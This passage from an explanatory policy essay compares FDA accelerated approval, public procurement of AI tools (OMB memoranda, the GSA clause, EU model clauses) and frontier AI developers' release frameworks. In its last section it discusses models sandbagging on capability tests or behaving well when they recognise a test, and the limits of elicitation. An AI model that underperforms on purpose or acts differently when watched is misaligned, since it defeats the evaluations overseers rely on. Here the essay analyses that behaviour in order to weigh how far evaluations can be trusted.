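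Removing Makena took another four years. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but the manufacturer, Covis, contested the proposal. An advisory panel voted 14 to 1 against the drug in October 2022. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Makena Saga Shows How Hard it is to Remove Unproven Drug* (2023) reports that Covis still argued that the trial was inconclusive and that Makena was better than nothing because no other drug existed. The FDA finally withdrew its approval in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal. Fortune (2023) described it as the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market.

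Any vendor could argue that there was no alternative to a product an organisation has come to rely on. This is a poor argument when the product doesn't work, but it is effective because users fear losing the product.

Withdrawal has become quicker since then. When the maker of Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, contested its removal under the new procedure, the process took seven months. The latest withdrawal, of Zepzelca, was uncontested. The FDA approved the drug in June 2020 for a type of lung cancer because it shrank tumours. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that patients in the 724-person confirmatory trial lived a median of 8.7 months on the drug alone, compared with 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The manufacturer announced this result on 12 June 2026, after patients had been taking the drug for six years,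 and the FDA had withdrawn approval for that use by 30 September.

Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows how relying on a surrogate can go wrong. The FDA approved it in June 2021 because it removed amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains. Companies normally use a surrogate because nobody has yet measured the real benefit, but Biogen had already run two large trials that measured patients' memory and thinking, and their results conflicted. The FDA's advisers voted against ordinary approval, the agency then turned to accelerated approval, and three of the advisers resigned. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that this raised the question of why a surrogate should count when direct evidence already exists and isn't good enough.

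Biogen had until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial. In January 2024 it announced it was dropping the drug and ending the trial, so researchers will probably never learn whether Aduhelm helps patients. Plaque had some value as a surrogate, since a related drug, Leqembi, both removed it and modestly slowed patients' decline. But regulators can't assume that a surrogate that works for one product will work for the next.

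An AI assistant can also be judged by surrogate measures, such as the hours it saves and the caseworkers' opinion of it. If the office has compared decisions made with and without the assistant and found more mistakes with it, a favourable staff survey should not be a reason to keep it.

### What a condition needs in order to work

In the three-year calculation, the pilot beats full use only because the audit arrives and the office acts on it. If a condition doesn't make both happen, the figures in the "no audit" column apply, and the office may also have a false sense of safety.

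Conditional approval makes sense only if somebody can learn the missing fact in the time allowed. Under the FDA's draft guide, the agency should not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is infeasible. Without an audit, a year-long pilot of the assistant would reveal nothing about what the vendor retains on its servers. The office can learn a lot from a pilot about common errors, but much less about rare ones. If the assistant drops an important fact from one file in 100, a check of 300 files has a 95% chance of catching at least one case. If the fault occurs in one file in 10,000, the chance is only 3%.

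Somebody also needs the duty and the means to learn the missing facts. When the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it required the manufacturer to run a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) found that only 21 had enrolled by late 2025. Liver damage was one of the harms the study was supposed to assess, and the FDA meanwhile identified dozens of cases with a possible or probable link to the drug. Tavneos had ordinary approval, but a study required under conditional approval can stall in the same way.

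Such delays are common, though most companies eventually meet their requirements. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from July 2026, reports that companies had done so for nearly nine in ten drugs with follow-up requirements. The time they take is also informative. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, and found that the drugs with the greatest benefit tended to convert soonest. An office should likewise take some notice if its vendor keeps postponing an audit.

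The office has to be able to stop using the assistant. The contract must allow this, but the practical obstacles may be larger. If the county leaves caseworker posts empty because the assistant has reduced the workload, by the second year it may have nobody to read the files. Like Makena's defenders, it could then say truthfully that there was no alternative. Keeping some caseworkers on unassisted files avoids this and provides a comparison group.

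Finally, permission should lapse if the evidence does not come, because a company whose approval continues by default gains from every month of delay. The FDA approved Exondys 51, another drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 2016. The drug is meant to restore a missing muscle protein. Agency staff thought the protein would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit, but it had reached less than 1% in the trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the manufacturer, Sarepta, missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug.

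Automatic expiry has a drawback. Suppose the harm continues and no audit comes. If the office moves from the pilot to full use anyway, the plan is worth 108. If it stops, the plan is worth only 0.85 × 40 − 0.15 × 120 = 16, because the vendor was probably deleting the files. So if an audit had a 30% chance of happening without an expiry rule, the rule would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance to about 68%. This seems achievable when the vendor controls the answer and would lose the contract by refusing. It's much less likely when the facts are held by a developer that has no dealings with the county.

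An expiry date also requires both sides to agree beforehand on what counts as failure. Ocaliva, a liver drug, failed its confirmatory trial, but in a separate comparison patients who took it did better than untreated patients. The FDA left the drug on the market while considering more data, then found further safety problems and asked the manufacturer to withdraw it in 2025.

### AI pilots and regulatory sandboxes

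Many AI pilots are weakest at measuring the outcomes that matter. In the last three months of 2024, the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants. It reported in June 2025 that they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day, by their own estimates. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its 1,000 licences over the same months and also looked for effects on output. In August 2025 it reported no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive. People using Copilot wrote summaries of reports faster and better than people without it, which is encouraging for the benefits office, but they analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately.

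Self-reported time is a particularly poor surrogate. In a randomised trial published in July 2025 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

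A regulatory sandbox is a more formal arrangement, in which a regulator lets companies test a product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which the company and the authority agree on a plan, the authority can suspend the tests if it finds serious risks, and the company receives a report at the end. Someone therefore has a duty to learn the facts, but the report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, so a county considering the product may never see it.

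The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox come closer to a condition that works. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. Participants generally must give informed consent, and they can withdraw and ask for their data to be deleted. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. These rules handle stopping and expiry well, but they can't guarantee that six months is long enough to reveal a rare fault or that deleted data is really gone.

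Utah has gone further in letting an AI system act alone. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system handles that class by itself. This review is a real condition because it produces a measurable result before the riskier stage begins, but 250 renewals is a fairly small sample. If the doctors found no errors in it, the true error rate could still be a little over 1%, which would matter a lot for a medicine that is dangerous at the wrong dose.

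The benefits office could follow the same order at little expense. It could begin by removing the names and addresses from several hundred closed cases, having the assistant summarize them, and asking experienced caseworkers to compare the summaries with the full files. This would save no staff time at first, and a file can sometimes identify a person even without a name and address, but no claimant's payment would depend on the result. The assistant would receive live files only after an auditor had checked the vendor's servers, and it would switch off on a fixed date unless a named official had seen the evidence and signed to continue.

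## How procurement law deals with undisclosed facts

The phased plan for the benefits office requires the vendor to let in an auditor and accept that the assistant will be switched off on a fixed date. The vendor has little reason to agree to either if the signed contract doesn't mention them, so the office has to secure both before it signs. Procurement law, the rules on how public bodies buy from outside suppliers, shapes what the office can demand at each stage and who bears the loss if a fact remains unknown.

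### Who bears the loss at each stage

A public buyer usually begins by publishing its requirements. If the county requires vendors to delete every file within 30 days, a vendor that won't commit to this can't win the contract. But American agencies generally have to show that a restrictive requirement reflects a real need, because a company that can't meet it may challenge the purchase. The county can easily justify a deletion deadline for files full of medical letters, but a complete list of training sources is harder to justify for a tool that only summarises. If the county requires that list and every vendor refuses to supply it, the county gets no bids and claimants keep waiting.

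The county can also ask bidders for documents. Leaving an answer blank hurts a vendor's bid only if the county has announced that it will reject incomplete bids or mark them down. Otherwise the county is worse off, because its officials have to choose without the missing fact.

When an agency scores documentation, a vendor that withholds facts loses points but can still win. Suppose the county gives 10 of its 100 points for documentation. One vendor answers every question and scores 78 overall. Another answers none and loses all ten points, but still wins with 81 because it is cheaper. The county ends up with the assistant it knows least about. Agencies generally have to score bids by the criteria they announced, so the county can't decide afterwards that the missing answers should have counted for more.

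When a buyer can't establish a fact about a system, the contract can include a promise from the vendor instead. The county may not know whether the vendor keeps files, but the vendor can promise to delete them and to pay damages if it doesn't. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether the vendor has kept that promise, and the vendor bears the loss from a breach only if somebody discovers it. Otherwise, the claimants do.

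A bidder has to satisfy the agency to win a contract, but once the contract begins, a federal agency that ends it for the supplier's default has to prove the default. If it can't, the law treats the termination as one for the government's convenience, and the government pays for the work done and some of the supplier's costs of stopping. A missing fact that tends to hurt the supplier before the award therefore tends to hurt the agency afterward. The agency can partly avoid this by writing the contract so that failing to supply the fact is itself a default.

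### What federal agencies must request

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out what federal agencies must request when they buy a large language model. The memorandum implements an executive order against "woke AI", whose two principles are that a model should be truthful about facts and should not favour ideological dogmas. The documents agencies must request are mainly for checking those principles, not for protecting privacy or preventing harmful errors.

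Agencies must request at least four things: the developer's policy on acceptable uses; a summary document (a model, system or data card); resources such as user guides; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The cards would be the most useful to the benefits office because they often summarise how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. But Vought notes that vendors rarely produce all three types of card, so a vendor can satisfy the request with a system card that contains very little about training data.

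An agency that needs more can request details of the training steps that affect accuracy, the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask a vendor that didn't build the model to disclose its own changes, such as extra filters or further training. That would help the benefits office, whose vendor may know little about the original model but knows what it has added. These requests should still concern the two principles, so an agency worried about retention needs another source of authority to ask about it.

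The memorandum advises agencies, where practicable, not to make vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This seems sensible for most purchases. An official can't tell from a model's billions of weights whether it plays down women's needs, and a leak could cost the developer a great deal. The office would learn more by testing the model on its own files.

Vendors that resell another company's model are a harder problem, because what they can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to help. The memorandum acknowledges this and leaves agencies to take it into account, but it also requires them to obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies, without specifying how much is enough. Agencies must make the relevant terms material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

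M-26-04 supplements two memoranda from April 2025. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires contracts to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent. M-25-21, on using AI, covers "high-impact" systems, including those whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions about access to benefits. An agency must test such a system before use, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. If a missing fact prevents the agency from meeting these requirements, it must stop using the system unless it grants a waiver.

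M-26-04's two-year term ends on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The memorandum covers new purchases, and agencies should add its terms to existing contracts where practicable. None of the three memoranda binds a county.

### From the March draft to the October clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, has written contract terms that come closer to addressing the benefits office's questions. In March 2026 it released a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Companies immediately objected to its breadth and its ban on foreign AI, as Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) recounts. GSA published a heavily revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August.

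GSA issued the final text of the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause took effect on 19 October, but that contracting officers could use it immediately and may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another round of public comment.

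Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the first two drafts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, covers the last round of changes. The next table shows the main differences.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any purchase of AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products | Purchases of language-model tools that process government data, including document and productivity tools |
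| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
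| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA made concessions to contractors on most points but strengthened the power to suspend. The final clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. This matters because a vendor's standard terms may allow retention that the negotiated contract forbids.

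The cap on removal costs leaves considerable risk with the buyer. On a $200,000 order, the contractor would owe at most $50,000 towards removing the system, even if replacing it cost the agency several times as much. The cap doesn't apply to some losses, such as damages for a data leak, but rebuilding a team of caseworkers could easily cost more.

### What the clause requires on the three missing facts

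The clause does the least about training data. Under the March draft, a contractor had to supply existing commercial documents on request, such as system cards and descriptions of known biases and bias-testing methods. It did not have to name its data sources or produce new measurements, so unmeasured facts could stay unmeasured. Crowell & Moring reports that the June draft added a protection for source code, model weights and trade secrets. The government can still request documents and testing methods connected to the unbiased AI principles under the final clause, according to *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026).

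The clause gives developers a small reward for openness. Contractors don't have to pass on the terms about foreign control if they use a fully open model, meaning one whose training data, code and weights anyone can inspect. A model with only its weights published doesn't qualify. The reward seems too narrow to persuade many companies to publish their training data, since it mostly matters to developers with foreign connections.

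The terms on retention are much stronger. GSA's March draft banned contractors from using government data to train or improve any model, and from keeping it beyond the scope and duration the contract allowed. It also required them to keep the data separate from other customers' data, and to log and justify any access by their staff. The June draft kept the ban on training. The final clause lets companies that provide hosting, support or security handle government data "only to the extent necessary" for the contract.

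When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the data and document the deletion in writing, unless the government directs otherwise. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that this covers model weights the contractor has fine-tuned for the government, as well as search indexes, caches and backups. A requirement this broad is more useful than a promise to delete only the uploaded files.

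But the duty to delete begins only when the contract ends. If the benefits office signed a five-year contract on these terms, a claimant's file could stay on the vendor's servers for five years. The good case in the invented payoff table was a vendor that deletes each file as soon as the summary is done, and the office would have to write that term into the contract itself.

The clause requires the contractor to make reasonable efforts, before replacing or discontinuing a model, to let the government use the new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any material change that makes outputs materially more biased, weakens safeguards, or makes the system less accurate or truthful. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any harm it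 found.

The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change as harmful, not from when it makes the change. Suppose an update on 1 October causes the assistant to omit appeal deadlines, and the contractor notices on 20 November. It can comply by telling the office as late as 27 November, after eight weeks of faulty summaries. A contractor that never notices the harm has no duty to report it, so one that tests its updates carefully will have more to report than one that doesn't test them. The duty also doesn't cover changes that the vendor regards as improvements, such as shorter summaries, even if they leave out something a caseworker needs. The office could borrow another term from the March draft, which required 30 days' notice before a contractor made a planned change to the list of AI systems it had disclosed.

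Changes by another company are even harder to catch. If a third-party developer retires a model, the contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days of receiving it. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor that took all five days would still leave its customer 54 days to test a replacement. But if a developer updates a model without announcing it, the contractor has no notice to pass on.

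The government's right to test is probably the most valuable part of the clause, because it depends less on what the contractor notices. An agency can run automated tests on the system as its employees use it. The March draft required the contractor to provide the tools for this, while the final clause requires only best efforts to provide them. If a system records which model handled a request, the contractor must also make a summary of those records available, which could reveal that the contractor had started sending some requests to a different model.

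If the contractor materially violates the clause, for example by training a model on government files, it must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. Like the seven-day notice, this requirement depends on the contractor to report itself. The agency can suspend use at any time without proving a breach, but it may have to keep paying during the suspension unless the contract says otherwise.

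A county might be able to buy on these terms. State and local governments can order technology through GSA's main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and GSA scheduled the clause for inclusion there in November. For purchases outside the catalogue, the office could copy the clause into its own contracts, though a vendor may reject terms from a county that it would accept from the federal government.

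### Objections to the clause

Industry groups argued that GSA was asking companies to vouch for things they didn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made this point about contractors that neither own nor operate the model. BSA, a software trade group, wanted to limit the clause to developers and exempt most companies that build services on their models, because those companies probably couldn't comply. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models and asked for a phased start. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the proposal.

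The complaint about control is partly right, because a contractor can't force a large developer to reveal its training data. But if the contractor doesn't bear the loss, the agency and the people it serves will, and they have even less influence over the developer. The contractor can at least choose a different model or charge for the risk. Holding the contractor responsible for a change that the developer concealed from everyone is harder to defend. GSA's compromise keeps the contractor responsible for implementing the clause but requires only best efforts in vetting subcontractors.

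Nvidia wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts this principle. It works well for data retention, since a company that never receives a claimant's file can't keep it. It works much less well for training data. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never receives government data and so has no duties under the clause, even though it may be the only company that knows what the model was trained on.

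The Coalition warned earlier that heavy requirements could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. That would be a real harm, especially if small vendors left first, but the prediction comes from the companies that would have to comply. The number of vendors that decline to sign in the first year should be better evidence.

Critics outside industry worried more about the government's power than about gaps in disclosure. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whom Will quotes, doesn't know what GSA means by the "unsolicited ideological content" that agencies may test for. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final text a significant improvement, but thinks officials could still use the duty to prioritise accuracy and objectivity to pressure vendors politically. A vague test also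 makes a vendor's silence harder to interpret, because the vendor may be withholding documents for fear of how officials will read them.

### The European model clauses

European public buyers have model contract clauses that cover training data in more detail. An expert group supported by the European Commission published the first version in 2023, based on clauses that the city of Amsterdam had developed. It released an updated version in March 2025 to match the final text of the EU's AI Act. One set is for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter set is for others. The clauses are voluntary and are not an official position of the Commission.

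The high-risk clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must manage risks, keep technical documentation, use relevant and sufficiently representative training data, and check that data for bias. It may use the public body's data only as the contract allows. It must help the public body explain to an affected person how the system reached a result, including the main factors behind it.

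This promise gives the buyer a claim against the supplier if poor training data causes harm, even if the buyer never sees the data. However, a supplier that builds on another company's model may be no better able to make the promise than an American contractor. The clauses leave out liability and payment, which the parties have to settle in the main contract. A public body could therefore copy every clause and still receive very little money after a breach.

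A European counterpart of the benefits office might have to argue about which set of clauses applies. The AI Act treats systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, but it exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. A summarising assistant might qualify for this exemption, unless it profiles individuals. But if a caseworker reads only the summary, the office should probably use the high-risk clauses however the system is classified, which it can do voluntarily.

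### When an agency can't explain what it bought

A contract divides losses between the buyer and the vendor, but the people subject to a decision haven't signed it. Two American cases show what can happen when they challenge a system that the public body can't explain.

Houston's school district used a statistical system from SAS to score teachers by estimating how much they improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS treated the formulas as trade secrets, so the teachers couldn't check their scores, and the district didn't check them either. In May 2017, a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, though it rejected their other constitutional claims. The judge reasoned that a score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out.

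The court said that the proper remedy for basing such decisions on secret algorithms was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and it did not order SAS to reveal its formulas. The district later settled and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers, which was the use it had bought the scores for.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a different result in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after a judge considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will offend again. Its developer would not disclose how it weighted the factors. The court held that using the score did not violate Loomis's right to due process, because he could check the answers and public records the score was based on and the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

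The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required that judges receive written warnings with the score, including that the method is secret and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson said that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

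One can reconcile the cases by the role each score played. Houston's scores could largely determine whether a teacher kept a job, while the COMPAS score was officially one consideration among several. This distinction is not entirely satisfying, because a judge who has been warned about a score still doesn't know how far to discount it, and Loomis had more to lose than the teachers did. Neither ruling settles the matter nationally, since the Houston decision came from a trial court before any trial and *Loomis* binds only courts in Wisconsin.

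The benefits office is formally more like the Wisconsin court, because a caseworker makes the decision, but it is more like Houston when the caseworker reads only the summary. Unlike in either of those cases, a claimant can compare the summary with the file and point to the missing hospital admission without knowing how the model works. The office should therefore keep every summary that a caseworker used and show it to any claimant who appeals. This would give the claimant something to contest, which the Houston teachers lacked, though it would not reveal a pattern of bias across thousands of cases.

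### Precaution, burden of proof or condition

Procurement tools can serve any of the three responses to missing facts. The March draft's ban on foreign AI was a precaution, because it excluded a whole group of products without requiring evidence that any particular one was harmful. The final clause lets an agency suspend use at any time, which is also a precaution because the agency can act on a suspicion before it has proof.

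Mandatory requirements put the burden of proof on the vendor. M-26-04's minimum list mostly imposes a burden of production, which a thin system card may meet. The duty to obtain enough information adds a burden of persuasion, but each agency has to set its own standard. Scored documentation is weaker than either, because a vendor can make up for missing evidence with a low price. The Houston ruling puts a burden on the buyer, which may have to show that people can check a system's results before the buyer uses them to take away something important.

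Most of the GSA clause consists of conditions, including the terms on deletion, notice, testing and access to new versions. These make it fairly easy to stop using a system, but they don't ensure that anyone learns the missing facts. The clause gives the government a right to test but doesn't require it to, so if nobody tests, use continues. The county can add an expiry date with an option year, an ordinary device in public contracting. It signs for one year and extends the contract only if the current version has passed the office's own tests.

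## How developers decide to release frontier models

A developer decides to release the model inside the assistant before a county can test the assistant on its own files. The developer has most of the facts that the benefits office lacks, but it is unsure what the model can do at its best and whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Why a failed test proves little

Testers can confirm that a model is able to break into a test network by watching it do so, but they can't rule the ability out when it fails, because it might have succeeded with different instructions, better tools or more attempts. Getting a model's best performance, which testers call elicitation, takes skill and time, and an attacker with more of both than the testers may later succeed with the same model.

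Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who lets it try 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. In a public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model many attempts or having it reason in writing before it answered. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

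A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges, among other limits of its analysis, that its models may notice tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than the company believes.

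The more likely a test is to catch a danger, the more a clean result should reassure the developer. Suppose the developer starts with a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If the tests would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4%. If the model recognises half of the tests and holds back on those, the tests would reveal the ability only 45% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 19%.

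Nobody knows what share of hidden abilities the tests detect. Researchers can train a model to hide an ability and see whether the tests find it, but a model that learned to hide one by itself might do so differently. The developer therefore faces ambiguity, much as the benefits office does, although the developer has far more data.

### What three companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and sets out what the company will do if a model reaches them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

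| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons (two levels), sabotage by AI, automated research | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Misuse, AI research, misalignment |
| What a threshold triggers | Planned safeguards and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release and, at the higher of two levels, during development | A safety case before release |
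| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| If competitors do less | No unilateral commitment to the standard it recommends for the industry | May relax its requirements if it says so publicly | Its adoption of the measures may depend on theirs |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both take precautions before a model is shown to have dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model is below the alert threshold, the company assumes that this model and any others it builds before the next round of tests are below the critical level. That assumption depends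 on capabilities growing steadily between rounds rather than jumping.

Anthropic's wording has changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry standard unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe.

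In its policy, Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model that could automate AI research, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If every serious competitor can already make such an argument, it will match their precautions before going ahead. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

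In July 2026, Anthropic also narrowed its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. If AI doubled what researchers achieve but other causes slowed progress by the same amount, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because the overall pace would not have changed and might not accelerate. This is defensible, but AI could then account for half of all progress without meeting the threshold.

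The rules on disclosure have mostly become stricter. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and show where it has removed material. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. If the company justifies a decision largely by arguing that its competitors create the same risk anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the decision. But the July version guarantees the complete report only to at least 200 employees, while the previous version promised it to all staff with regular clearance.

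In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research group GovAI welcomes the reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI would rather see honest limits than promises a company won't keep, but it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI had already added its clause about competitors in 2025, when it also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. Five months later, Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

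### Claude Opus 4 and the evidence that came later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards (ASL-3) than any of its earlier models had, although it had not concluded that the model needed them. Its policy at the time required it to make an affirmative case that a model was well short of each capability threshold. Anthropic could no longer make that case for the threshold on helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

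In one test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under its ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic had placed the burden of proof on itself, and when it failed to meet that burden, it took precautions as if the danger were real. The precautions were fairly proportionate. Filters blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and tighter security made the model's weights harder to steal, so most customers lost very little. The risk meets most of Gardiner's conditions for precaution, but refusing to release the model would have given up much more than those conditions allow.

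What matters is whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and a written plan is only a surrogate for that. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt, in a real laboratory, tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. They randomly assigned some to use language models and the rest to use only the internet.

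Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These percentages represent about four and five people, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

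The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter. Opus 4 had raised scores in Anthropic's planning exercise by a factor of about 2.5, which falls just inside the trial's range, though the two studies measured different things.

Direct evidence of this kind took a summer of laboratory work, and the results came out in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide. By then Anthropic was already releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A drug company can wait for its trial because the molecule won't change in the meantime, but an AI developer that waited would learn about a model it had nearly finished replacing. The result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because nobody had the evidence in May 2025 and the filters were a much smaller burden than a nine-month delay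 would have been.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This let them look for and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had an equally capable model.

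This was a form of conditional approval. Anthropic started with a small group and could widen access later, but it could not recall an attack that somebody had already built with the model. It said that before widening access it needed better ways to detect and block dangerous outputs. The restriction also meant that organisations outside the group had to defend themselves without the model.

Anthropic's framework did not require any of this, because it has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research but none for hacking. The company was evidently willing to restrict a valuable product without a rule requiring it to. But its list of dangers, drawn up in advance, had left out hacking, the one that mattered most that spring, even though OpenAI's framework already covered it.

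### The judgement on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds. The lower threshold, which led to the safeguards on Opus 4, concerns novices and known weapons.

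Nobody can ethically run a trial in which such a team tries to create a new pandemic, so the judgement has to rest on narrower tests and expert opinion about what they imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic shares part of this worry, warning in the misalignment analysis of its August report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

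If a sudden jump is possible, a developer can infer little about the next model from how far the current one falls below the threshold. It would have to test each new model thoroughly before anyone, including its own staff, used it widely, and could not rely on the previous model's safety margin.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. The system card for Mythos 5.2 says the model has not met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a share-sale filing the next day, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's general progress.

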